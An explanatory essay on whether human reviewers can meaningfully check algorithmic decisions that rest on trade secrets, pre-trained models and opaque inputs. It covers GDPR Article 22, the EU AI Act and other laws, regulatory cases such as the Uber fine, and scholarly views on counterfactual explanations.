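# Human review of algorithmic decisions that rest on trade secrets, pre-trained models and opaque inputs

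## What a reviewer must be able to do, and what gets in the way

An automated decision is one that an algorithm makes or largely determines about a person. Banks use algorithms to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, public agencies to allocate benefits, and hospitals to plan treatment. Because an algorithm can be wrong about a particular person, many legislatures have promised some form of human review, in which a person re-examines the individual decision and has the power to change it. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to human intervention in certain decisions made without human involvement.

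The reviewer is usually an employee of the deployer, the organisation that uses the algorithm to decide about people. The deployer has often bought the model, or some of its input data, from another company, the supplier. The supplier may refuse to reveal how its product works, and it may be that nobody at the deployer knows where a given score came from. People disagree about whether a review can be meaningful under these conditions, partly because of confusion about the reviewer's job.

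### Before the decision, after it, and in court

"Human oversight" can refer to a caseworker who is involved before a decision takes effect, an employee who reviews it afterwards on request, or a judge who hears an appeal. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, draw on two examples from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. In the first, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, so the system's output has no effect until someone validates it. In the second, a system may reject a credit-card application by itself, as long as a human can review the rejection later.

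The caseworker in the benefits example is there so that the decision is not purely automatic. On Lazcoz and de Hert's reading of EU law, the review of the credit-card refusal serves the applicant's right to contest it, and it begins only when the applicant complains. They relay the researcher Reuben Binns's objection that some people lack the resources to complain, and that nobody complains about a loan the bank should have refused. A reviewer who works on request will therefore see wrongful refusals but hardly ever a wrongful approval.

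The applicant also needs enough information to challenge the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that evidence should trigger a review once it shows a serious possibility of error. That is a fairly low bar, but someone who knows only that the bank refused them may still be unable to meet it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) warns that the right to contest may become meaningless where people lack the information to use it, and questions whether an organisation that cannot support a challenge should automate the decision.

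A caseworker's involvement before a decision is issued can become a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were fully automated. A later review may therefore be the first time anyone examines a refusal, even if a caseworker handled it before it was issued.

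A court is independent of the deployer and can bind it, but it typically asks only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was right. The judge may also be unable to examine the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although the court could not verify the tool's proprietary method. The court required only that the score come with written warnings and not determine the sentence.

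### An invented case: the loan refused at 0.31

In an invented case, a bank refuses a loan because its model puts the applicant's risk of default at 0.31, above the bank's cut-off of 0.25. If the model is accurate, about 31 of every hundred applicants with this rating should fail to repay. The model has three inputs: the applicant's income, a credit score that the bank buys from a supplier, and a "stability" number that a language model infers from the descriptions of his bank transactions ("salary March", "rent", "transfer to Ana").

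The bank's risk model is a trained model, which means that engineers chose the general form of a formula and a training program then adjusted the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit the record of who repaid the bank's old loans. In an ordinary program, someone writes the rules, but here nobody wrote down a reason for any of the weights. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that, as a result, people may be unable to tell which parts of the finished system come from human instructions and which from patterns in the data.

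A supplier pre-trained the language model on a large collection of text, and the bank uses it unchanged. The bank did not choose the text and cannot repeat the training. If the text associated certain payments with a disorderly life, that association can carry over into the bank's lending.

A derived input is a value that a calculation or another model produced from other data, rather than one recorded about the applicant. Some derived inputs are harmless, such as a ratio of debt to income, which anyone who has both figures can recompute. The stability number is both derived and opaque, because the reviewer cannot trace where it came from or say what it measures. The credit score is also opaque to her, because the supplier computed it from payment records that she does not hold.

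When the applicant asks for a review, the reviewer opens his file and finds the following.

| Item | What she sees | What she cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Income | The figure and the payslip behind it | Nothing that matters here |
| Credit score | The number, its date and the supplier's name | The payment records and the supplier's formula |
| Stability | The number and its label | Which transaction texts moved it, what text the supplier trained the model on, what "stability" amounts to |
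| Risk of default | 0.31, with a bar chart that gives each input a share of the result | The formula that joins the three inputs |
| Cut-off | 0.25, with the passage of lending policy that sets it | Why the bank chose 0.25 |

This screen gives the reviewer a fair amount of information. It resembles the one in *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-review tool that shows the reviewer the model's probability, the contribution of each input, passages from the lending policy and the results of database queries. The design keeps these separate so that nobody mistakes a generated explanation for a model output or a bank rule. That is sensible, but in the invented case it would only arrange what the bank already has, and the right-hand column would stay the same.

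### The four tasks

The reviewer must be able to check that the inputs are right, see how they led to the result, judge whether that is an acceptable reason for it, and change the outcome. Similarly, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says an overseer needs the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role. The condition on information covers most of the reviewer's tasks, but it helps to separate them because different obstacles block different tasks. To meet that condition, an overseer has to understand the system's limitations, though not necessarily all its details.

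To check an input, a reviewer has to trace it back to its source. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for software that reads figures off financial documents, sets out what the reviewer should get with each figure: the exact characters on the page, their location, any rule that converted them and a confidence value. She should also be able to open the original image and reject the machine's reading. In the loan case, she can check the income this way by comparing the software's reading with the payslip. The same method fails for the stability number, even if the bank gives her every transaction text, because the number doesn't appear in them. She could read the texts and form her own impression of the applicant's life, but that would be a second estimate, not a check on the first. The credit score is hard to check for a simpler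 reason, which is that another company holds the payment record, and that record may contain a mistake. Opaque inputs and parts made by others can therefore stop a review before anyone examines the model.

Data protection can make review harder. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, calls for clear evidence that staff can trace every decision to its grounds, and for an interface that masks sensitive data the review does not strictly need. Transaction texts can reveal a clinic, a trade union or a church. A bank that masks them for good reasons may remove the only material that could have shown the reviewer that the stability number looked odd.

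To see how the inputs led to 0.31, she needs the formula or a substitute for it. Secrecy prevents this if the owner withholds the formula, and complexity prevents it if the formula is available but too large to follow. The bank's own model has only three inputs. If its builders used a simple weighted sum, it would be a readable model, and she could work through it with a calculator. But she could trace the result back only to the stability number, because the language model that produced that number may have billions of weights. The bar chart has the same limit. It is a feature attribution, a separate calculation that gives each input a share of the result. If stability has the largest share, she knows which input to examine, but not why the language model gave it that value.

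If she does find out, she must then judge whether the bank has an acceptable reason to refuse, which is a different question from whether the prediction will come true. In consumer credit, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes, there is no outcome yet to check a prediction against, and a human who decides unaided has no better access to the future than the model. If the bank refuses, no one will learn whether the applicant would have repaid this loan. But she can ask whether the bank should count this fact against him. Perhaps the number fell because he sends money to relatives abroad, or because he freelances and his pay arrives on irregular days. She might reject the first reason outright and accept the second only with evidence that people with irregular pay default more often. She cannot judge either reason without knowing what lowered the number, so the opaque input obstructs this step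 too.

The cut-off raises a similar question, but no technical obstacle prevents an answer. A lender concerned only with money would set the cut-off at 0.25 if a default cost it three times what a repaid loan earned, because a one-in-four chance of losing three would then offset a three-in-four chance of gaining one. Someone at the bank should be able to say whether the bank chose 0.25 for that reason.

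A reviewer needs authority more than insight to change an outcome. The EDPS describes Poland's public employment offices, where between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they had too many cases and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Publishing the algorithm would not have changed what those managers did. The EDPS checklist accordingly includes organisational measures: a maximum workload for each shift and a task description that explicitly states the power to override.

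Opacity still affects this last task indirectly. The document-recognition framework would have reviewers record a reason code for each action, and many employers will want something similar. A reviewer who could not tell what a score meant would find that an awkward reason to record against a number given to two decimals. The framework would also have organisations count the outcomes of review: machine errors that reviewers corrected, errors they accepted, correct outputs they changed needlessly, and ambiguities they passed on. These counts suit a misread payslip because it has a right answer. With the refused loan, the bank could count corrected inputs, but it would never learn whether the score of 0.31 was an error.

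### Why curing one kind of opacity leaves the others

Much of the literature on these obstacles uses a distinction that the researcher Jenna Burrell drew in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains that, under this distinction, a machine-learning system can be opaque because its developers deliberately conceal it, because the person examining it lacks technical skill, or because its workings do not fit human understanding, however skilled the person. Burrell describes the third kind as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

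If the supplier disclosed the weights of the language model that produces the stability number, the reviewer, who trained as a loan officer, would have a very large file of numbers she could not interpret. If the bank also assigned a machine-learning engineer to help her, he could run the model, alter a transaction text and see how the stability number changed. That would be real progress, but he would usually still be unable to explain why these texts produce this number in terms that a loan officer could accept or reject.

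COMPAS is the opposite case, because it is secret but, on Rost's account, simple enough that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the owner gave access. Disclosure would therefore remove most of the difficulty, though a defendant or judge without that training would still need an expert. The case also shows that simplicity helps little without access. Replacing a bank's language model with a short formula would not help the bank's reviewer if a supplier kept the formula secret.

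Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, find two usual justifications for deliberate secrecy: trade secrecy, and the fear that people will game the system by making themselves look more eligible than they are. For example, an applicant who learned which wording raises the stability number might relabel his transfers. If he instead learned that income counts and found a better-paid job, he would have become a better risk, and Cofone and Strandburg do not call that gaming. These are reasons to keep a model secret from competitors and applicants. The bank's own reviewer is neither, so they are not strong grounds for keeping the bank's own model from him or her. The supplier's model is different, because the bank itself is an outsider to the supplier.

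Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* lists these elements and adds that firms can claim the label for almost anything connected with their AI systems, including information that does not qualify. Cofone and Strandburg also think that such claims can shield self-serving choices and should not be accepted at face value.

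They are nearly as sceptical of complexity as an excuse for not disclosing information. Even when no expert can follow a model, an organisation can disclose the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices and the error rates across groups. If a reviewer learned that the risk model is wrong far more often for freelancers, she would have grounds to discount its result for a freelance applicant, but she would still not know how the model produced that applicant's score.

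Burrell made the distinction for algorithms, and it fits models better than inputs. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) instead distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and how new methods or additional data might change it. Deep opacity is relevant to the transaction texts, which the applicant's bank collected to record payments and which now serve as evidence about his character. Neither scheme quite captures a further difficulty. The supplier of the language model may have built it on a third company's model and kept no record of the text that went into it. In that case the information about where the stability number came from no longer exists, so nobody is withholding it from the reviewer and more training would not help her find it.

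## What the law requires of a human review

If the bank that refused the loan at 0.31 operates in the EU, the applicant's claim to a human review rests on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article bans some automated decisions except in three situations, two of which carry a right to human review. The applicant may therefore have a strong right to review or none, depending on how the bank reached its decision.

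### Article 22, step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The wording suggests that someone has to invoke the right, but regulators and the EU's Court of Justice read it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that is significant enough.

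The word "solely" is harder to apply. If a loan officer makes the decision herself and treats the model's estimate as one piece of evidence, Article 22 does not apply. But her signature alone does not exempt the bank. According to a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA, a case about a German credit agency, that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human makes the final decision.

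The second paragraph lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A bank would probably rely on the contract exception. European regulators read "necessary" narrowly and expect the organisation to show that no less intrusive method would work. A lender with thousands of applications a day can show this more easily than one with twenty.

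The right of review in Article 22(3) requires an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The applicant could express his point of view by explaining that he freelances and that his pay arrives on irregular days. Another GDPR provision gives the organisation a month to tell him what it has done about his request, with an extension of two more months allowed in complex cases. If a national law authorises the automated decision, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not explicitly require human review to be one of them.

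A fourth paragraph allows solely automated decisions to use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This rule could apply to the bank's stability number, because the transaction texts behind it can reveal such data. If nobody at the bank can say which texts affected the number, the bank will struggle to show that it complied.

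Article 22 does not specify what the reviewer must know. Other articles entitle the applicant to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how far trade secrets may limit that right. But Article 22 does not require a supplier to give the bank's reviewer any information.

If a loan officer was meaningfully involved before the refusal, the decision was not solely automated, so the applicant has no right under Article 22 to a human review. A bank therefore has a reason to claim that its staff were involved, and the applicant can dispute the claim only by showing that their involvement was not meaningful. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, deals mainly with the involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22,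 and adds that the same components are relevant to a review on request.

### When regulators call an intervention meaningful

The word "meaningful" comes from European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, not from the article itself. The guidelines require more than a token gesture and warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to escape the ban. The Dutch authority tried to explain in its draft what that takes in practice, and published its final guidance in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the announcement, describes questions and examples under the headings of people, technology and design, process, and governance. The EDPS report from the first section covers similar topics but explicitly offers no legal interpretation.

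Under the draft, the reviewer should consider all data relevant to the decision, which may be more than the algorithm processed. An algorithm might flag an exceptionally high amount as fraud when a person would see that someone had misplaced a comma. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person concerned has a protected address. According to the draft, the decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to decide which facts matter.

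This test concerns how much a reviewer considers more than how well they understand the model. The bank's reviewer could meet much of it by asking the applicant about his income and reading his answer, without learning how the language model works. The draft also has a more demanding question for organisations, which is whether reviewers can disregard, complement or correct the data in the algorithm. Being able to disregard the data may be the most useful of these when an input is opaque. If the bank's software let her remove the stability number and recalculate the risk, she could at least see whether the refusal depended on it. If the model required all three inputs, the bank would have to provide another way to check this.

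The draft says that organisations can generally arrange meaningful intervention well where an algorithm follows a fixed formula or decision tree, but that the complexity of machine learning can make results difficult to explain. It does not call review of machine learning systems impossible, and a footnote mentions techniques under development that may give enough insight. The draft does not settle the case that matters most here, in which a reviewer has the relevant facts but cannot follow how the machine used them.

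A numerical score can make reviewers doubt their own judgement. In one of the draft's examples, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes from experience that he lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given his cover letter a 9 for leadership. The assessor starts to doubt her judgement, which she finds harder to explain than the score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also concedes that human reviewers may have biases that an algorithm lacks and may struggle to weigh many factors at once.

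The reviewer also needs enough time, and how much depends on the task. The EDPS compares checking that a picture shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows a traffic offence. It also cites Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. They had the power to override the system and, according to the EDPS, understood it well enough to do so.

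Reviewers' competence was the main problem in the Basque Country, where police and judges use a scale that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many of them reportedly lacked the training to interpret its results and were unsure how to use the scores in their decisions.

In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Pressure from an employer can also discourage reviewers from using authority they formally have. The Dutch draft gives the hypothetical example of a company that assesses claims for insurers. Its assessors can approve a claim, but the company instructs them not to decide for the policyholder too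 often.

The two regulators define the goal slightly differently. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if the reviewer's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. Under the Dutch draft, the test is mainly whether the reviewer had the means and freedom to decide. The Dutch test is much easier to apply to credit, because a bank cannot easily show that reviewing a refusal improved anything. But the Dutch regulator presents the draft as a tool, not a checklist, so an organisation that can answer every question in it still has no guarantee that a court will agree its review was meaningful.

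### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation. The complaint, which concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

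Uber's software checked for low customer ratings and for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without intending to complete. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority classed temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings, as automated decisions because no human intervened at all. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

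Uber disputes part of the factual finding as well as the size of the fine. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), a Reuters report, the company says fraud suspensions were usually brief and did not become permanent without human review. It also says it never automated permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber told Nairametrics, a Nigerian business outlet, that it had ended the fraud process in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022. The company has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

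The amount of Uber's fine may well change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the total value of announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge. The article puts Uber's fine at about 1.85 per cent of its worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent.

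Even if the fine survives, it gives little guidance on how good a review has to be. The authority found that nobody at Uber looked at the cases before the software acted, so it did not need to decide whether a hurried or badly informed review would have been enough. That question might reach a court in the dispute over permanent deactivations, if Uber produces evidence that employees took part and the authority replies that their involvement was a formality.

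### When an organisation cannot show that anyone reviewed

Regulators have also criticised organisations that do have staff in the process. In its advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use algorithms to select cases for checking without a specific law, provided a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. An algorithm that picks out tax returns for inspection would be an example. The organisation must examine the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically.

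The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reported in a policy response that the regulator had raised three concerns about its selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. ANP's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), a news agency report, says that the tax authority failed ten of the regulator's twelve checks and still could not show meaningful intervention. A spokesperson expected it to take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

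The GDPR puts the burden of proof on organisations, which must demonstrate that they comply, so the regulator did not have to find a taxpayer whom the algorithm had wronged. An employer or bank that keeps no record of what its reviewers looked at or how often they changed a result is in a weak position, even if some of them did the job carefully.

In October 2026 the authority reported on a check of 29 debt collection agencies. The agencies use algorithms to estimate the chance of collecting a debt, and to search registers and the internet for contact details, bank and business data and social media activity. News reports differ on the main finding. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* reports that agencies take some decisions fully automatically, while ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* says only that the authority sees a real chance that they do so without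 realising it.

A debt collector who thinks of a score as a way to sort the day's files may not notice that it has determined who gets a payment plan and who gets a summons. The trade association told reporters that the authority had not contacted it beforehand and that it could not tell whether the sample reflected its members' practice. It agreed that decisions with serious consequences need a human assessment. The authority planned to meet the sector in early December.

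### Whether people know they can ask

A review on request helps only those who ask for one. The Dutch authority commissioned a survey of people's awareness of their data rights. The research firm Invior carried it out in April 2025, and the authority published it a year later. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that 1,480 of the 10,000 panel members invited completed it. Of these, 37 per cent did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, while 89 per cent knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

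The true level of awareness is probably lower. People who join an online panel and finish a questionnaire about algorithms are likely to be more at ease with computers than other people, and the researchers corrected only for age and gender. The list of rights shown to respondents also included a false one, a right not to be treated by a computer. Since 37 per cent believed it existed, some of those who recognised the real right may only have found it plausible.

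Among respondents, 19 per cent had experienced an adverse decision that an organisation could not explain. Fewer than half of them complained to the organisation, and 39 per cent complained to nobody. The most common reason for not complaining was that they did not know they could.

People often do not suspect that an algorithm was involved in a decision about them. One scenario in the survey was based on the real case of a man called Jason, who was never invited to view social housing, although others in his position were. He asked for his data and discovered that software had miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first selection. When respondents read about a situation like his, only 36 per cent thought an algorithm was a likely cause. A human reviewer could have corrected the mistake in minutes from Jason's payslips, but he first had to find out that a decision had been made.

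### Reviews under other laws

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations there may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, and strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. If an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must generally give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations must also consider how far profiling produced a decision when they judge whether human involvement was meaningful, which makes it harder to count a clerk's confirmation of a score as meaningful involvement.

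The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has long said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. A bank's reviewer who sees an input's name and value has, in a sense, considered it. The ICO does not directly address in the guidance whether that is enough when nobody knows what the input means.

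California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated tools used for significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing or jobs. From January 2027, businesses that already use such tools must generally let people opt out, unless they let people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the tool's output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output together with other relevant information, including what the person appealing submits. For some hiring and work-allocation tools, a business may not have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

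The requirement to "know how to interpret the output" is modest. A loan officer who can read 0.31 as a risk of default and compare it with the cut-off could plausibly meet it without knowing how the model calculated the figure.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 promised people the main reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. The appeal had to include human review only "if technically feasible", and an organisation could withhold the appeal where delay might endanger someone's life or safety. State law is changing quickly. In 2026 Connecticut passed Public Act 26-15, and Colorado replaced its 2024 Act with SB 26-189. The 2024 appeal provision therefore shows how a legislature can limit the duty to provide human review, but not what a Colorado lender must do today.

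The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, places duties on suppliers as well as deployers. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias and override a result. A separate article requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, but none of these provisions entitles him to a review on request.

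| Law | Is a review owed? | By whom? | With what information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision was solely automated and rests on a contract or consent | A person acting for the organisation, with authority and competence according to regulators | The article is silent; regulators expect all relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Generally yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the organisation | The ICO expects all available input data and other relevant factors |
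| California's rules | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | A reviewer who can interpret the output and change the decision | The output and other relevant information, including what the person submits |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | No, but someone must oversee the system and the person can ask for an explanation | Trained staff whom the deployer assigns | Whatever the supplier's design and instructions make understandable |

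Article 14 addresses the reviewer's problem most directly, because it requires the company that built the system to make it understandable to its users. But it covers the system's capacities and limits in general, so a supplier might comply without enabling anyone to trace one applicant's score. A 2026 amendment postponed it and the other high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the original timetable applied from August 2026. Since it covers only systems on the high-risk list, lawyers may well disagree about whether anyone can use it before the postponed duties begin.

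### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would state when an organisation may take a solely automated decision, replacing a person's right not to be subject to one. The three permitted situations would stay the same. The important change is that an organisation could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would largely undo the narrow reading of "necessary". The third paragraph, which contains the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, would remain.

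PPC Land suggests that this text would have changed the analysis of the Uber case. Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automated deactivation to run its contracts with drivers. But the proposal would not have settled the whole case, because Uber would still have had to tell drivers about the decisions and let them appeal to a person.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. A summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists several Council changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The Commission's wording may therefore reach the negotiations unchanged, although a short summary is weak evidence for that. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position when SCL wrote, and talks cannot begin until it does.

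If the Commission's version became law, a bank could justify full automation more easily, so it would have less reason to involve a loan officer before the decision is made. The review afterwards would then matter more.

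## Four views on whether such a review can work

Some scholars think a reviewer can do her job without following how the machine used the facts, as long as she knows what the result depended on. Others want her to put the score aside and decide the case herself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would keep models that people cannot interpret out of important decisions, and the policy scholar Ben Green would require public bodies to prove that a system works before anyone relies on a reviewer to correct it. They disagree more about facts, such as how often reviewers notice errors, than about what a person deserves.

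### Reasons are enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make the best-known case for leaving the model closed, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A person might want an explanation in order to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change before applying again. In their view, none of these depends on the internal logic of the system. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000.

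A counterfactual explanation gives the values *v₁, v₂, …* of certain variables that led a model to return score *p*, and the values *v₁′, v₂′, …* that would have led it to return *p′* if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. But Wachter and colleagues think that several counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one, since people can change some facts about themselves more easily than others.

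The idea has roots in the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would stop believing it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition, so that a fact explains someone's belief if she would not hold the belief without that fact. The belief need not be sensible, and they give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. Such an explanation could be useful to a reviewer. If she learned that a loan refusal had depended on the applicant's star sign, she could overturn it without knowing anything else about the model.

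A comparison with human officials strengthens the case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes critics who think that a right to explanation may hold algorithms to a stricter standard of transparency than the institutions around them. A loan officer who refuses an application cannot report what happened in her brain, and her manager reviews only the reasons she gives.

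1. A review has to establish whether a decision rested on correct facts and acceptable reasons.
2. When an official made the decision, a reviewer can establish this from the official's reasons, without access to the thinking that produced them.
3. When an algorithm made it, counterfactual explanations show which facts the result depended on.
4. An organisation can produce these explanations without disclosing the model's internal logic or making anyone understand it.
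5. A reviewer can therefore examine an algorithm's decision as well as an official's, even if the model is secret or too complex to follow.

Wachter and colleagues want organisations to offer counterfactuals for both approvals and refusals, even when a human took part in the decision. Applicants would then not have to prove that a decision was solely automated before getting an explanation. The organisation would have to compute the counterfactuals when it made the decision or keep a copy of the model it used, because a later version might give a different answer. It could also promise in a contract to approve anyone who met the stated condition within a certain period.

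This works well for income in the case of the loan refused at 0.31. Suppose the bank recorded €2,300 a month and, according to the explanation, €2,700 would have lowered the risk to 0.25. If the applicant has a second job paying €500 that the bank missed, the reviewer has found the error and knows that it changed the outcome.

A counterfactual explanation works badly for the stability number. If the bank explains that it would have approved the loan with a stability of 0.7 instead of 0.4, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can check the 0.4 or judge whether it is a good reason to refuse. The comparison with the loan officer fails here, because a manager who heard that an applicant seemed "unstable" could ask the officer what she meant. Wachter and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it is important to understand how a system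 works or the reasons for a decision, and that they do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

Defenders of the view can reply that a reviewer can put further questions to a model too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* considers single counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of their own. The applicant could relabel "transfer to Ana" as "my share of the rent" and see whether the refusal stands. He would learn a good deal about what the stability number measures. The bank can arrange this only because it runs the language model itself. But it buys the credit score as a finished number, so only the supplier could test what would have changed it.

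### Decide afresh

A reviewer who ignores the score does not need any of this. Wachter and colleagues point out that the GDPR leaves open what should happen after someone contests a decision. A person could decide again, with or without the algorithm's result, or the algorithm could decide again, after a person has checked the data or with nobody involved. If a person decides without the algorithm, an explanation of the old decision may be informative but has no practical effect on the new one.

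On their reading, a fresh human decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant cannot use Article 22 to contest it again. Since the later SCHUFA judgment, this gap mainly affects people whose reviewer put the score aside, and who therefore got the most independent review.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the theory behind this view and calls it "justifiable AI". He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or bias, but the written judgment has to rest on facts and legal sources, and nobody expects it to record which neurons fired. Górski thinks most explanation software offers something close to such a record, which helps developers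 find bugs but does little for borrowers. Even the source code, weights and training data would not tell an applicant anything he could act on.

He compares a bank that buys a credit score with a court that hears an expert witness. A Polish court may depart from the expert's opinion. If it follows the opinion, as it usually does, it cannot justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert has decided the matter. By the same standard, a bank that refuses a loan "because the score was low" has not justified the refusal.

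Górski writes mainly about a bank's duties to its customer, but the argument comes close to requiring a fresh decision. If the bank must have reasons that hold up without the score, someone has to check whether it has them.

1. A person can fairly demand an outcome that the relevant facts and rules support.
2. An account of how a model produced its score does not settle whether they support it.
3. A reviewer who has the file, the rules and the authority to decide can settle this without the score.
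4. A review can therefore be meaningful even if nobody understands the model, provided that the reviewer reaches her own conclusion and can defend it.

Górski finds legal support for EU borrowers in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. It entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a credit assessment whenever the assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if it is not "solely" automated. The explanation must cover the logic, significance and effects of the processing, and he takes this to require more than technical detail. He also argues that in credit scoring this right displaces the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

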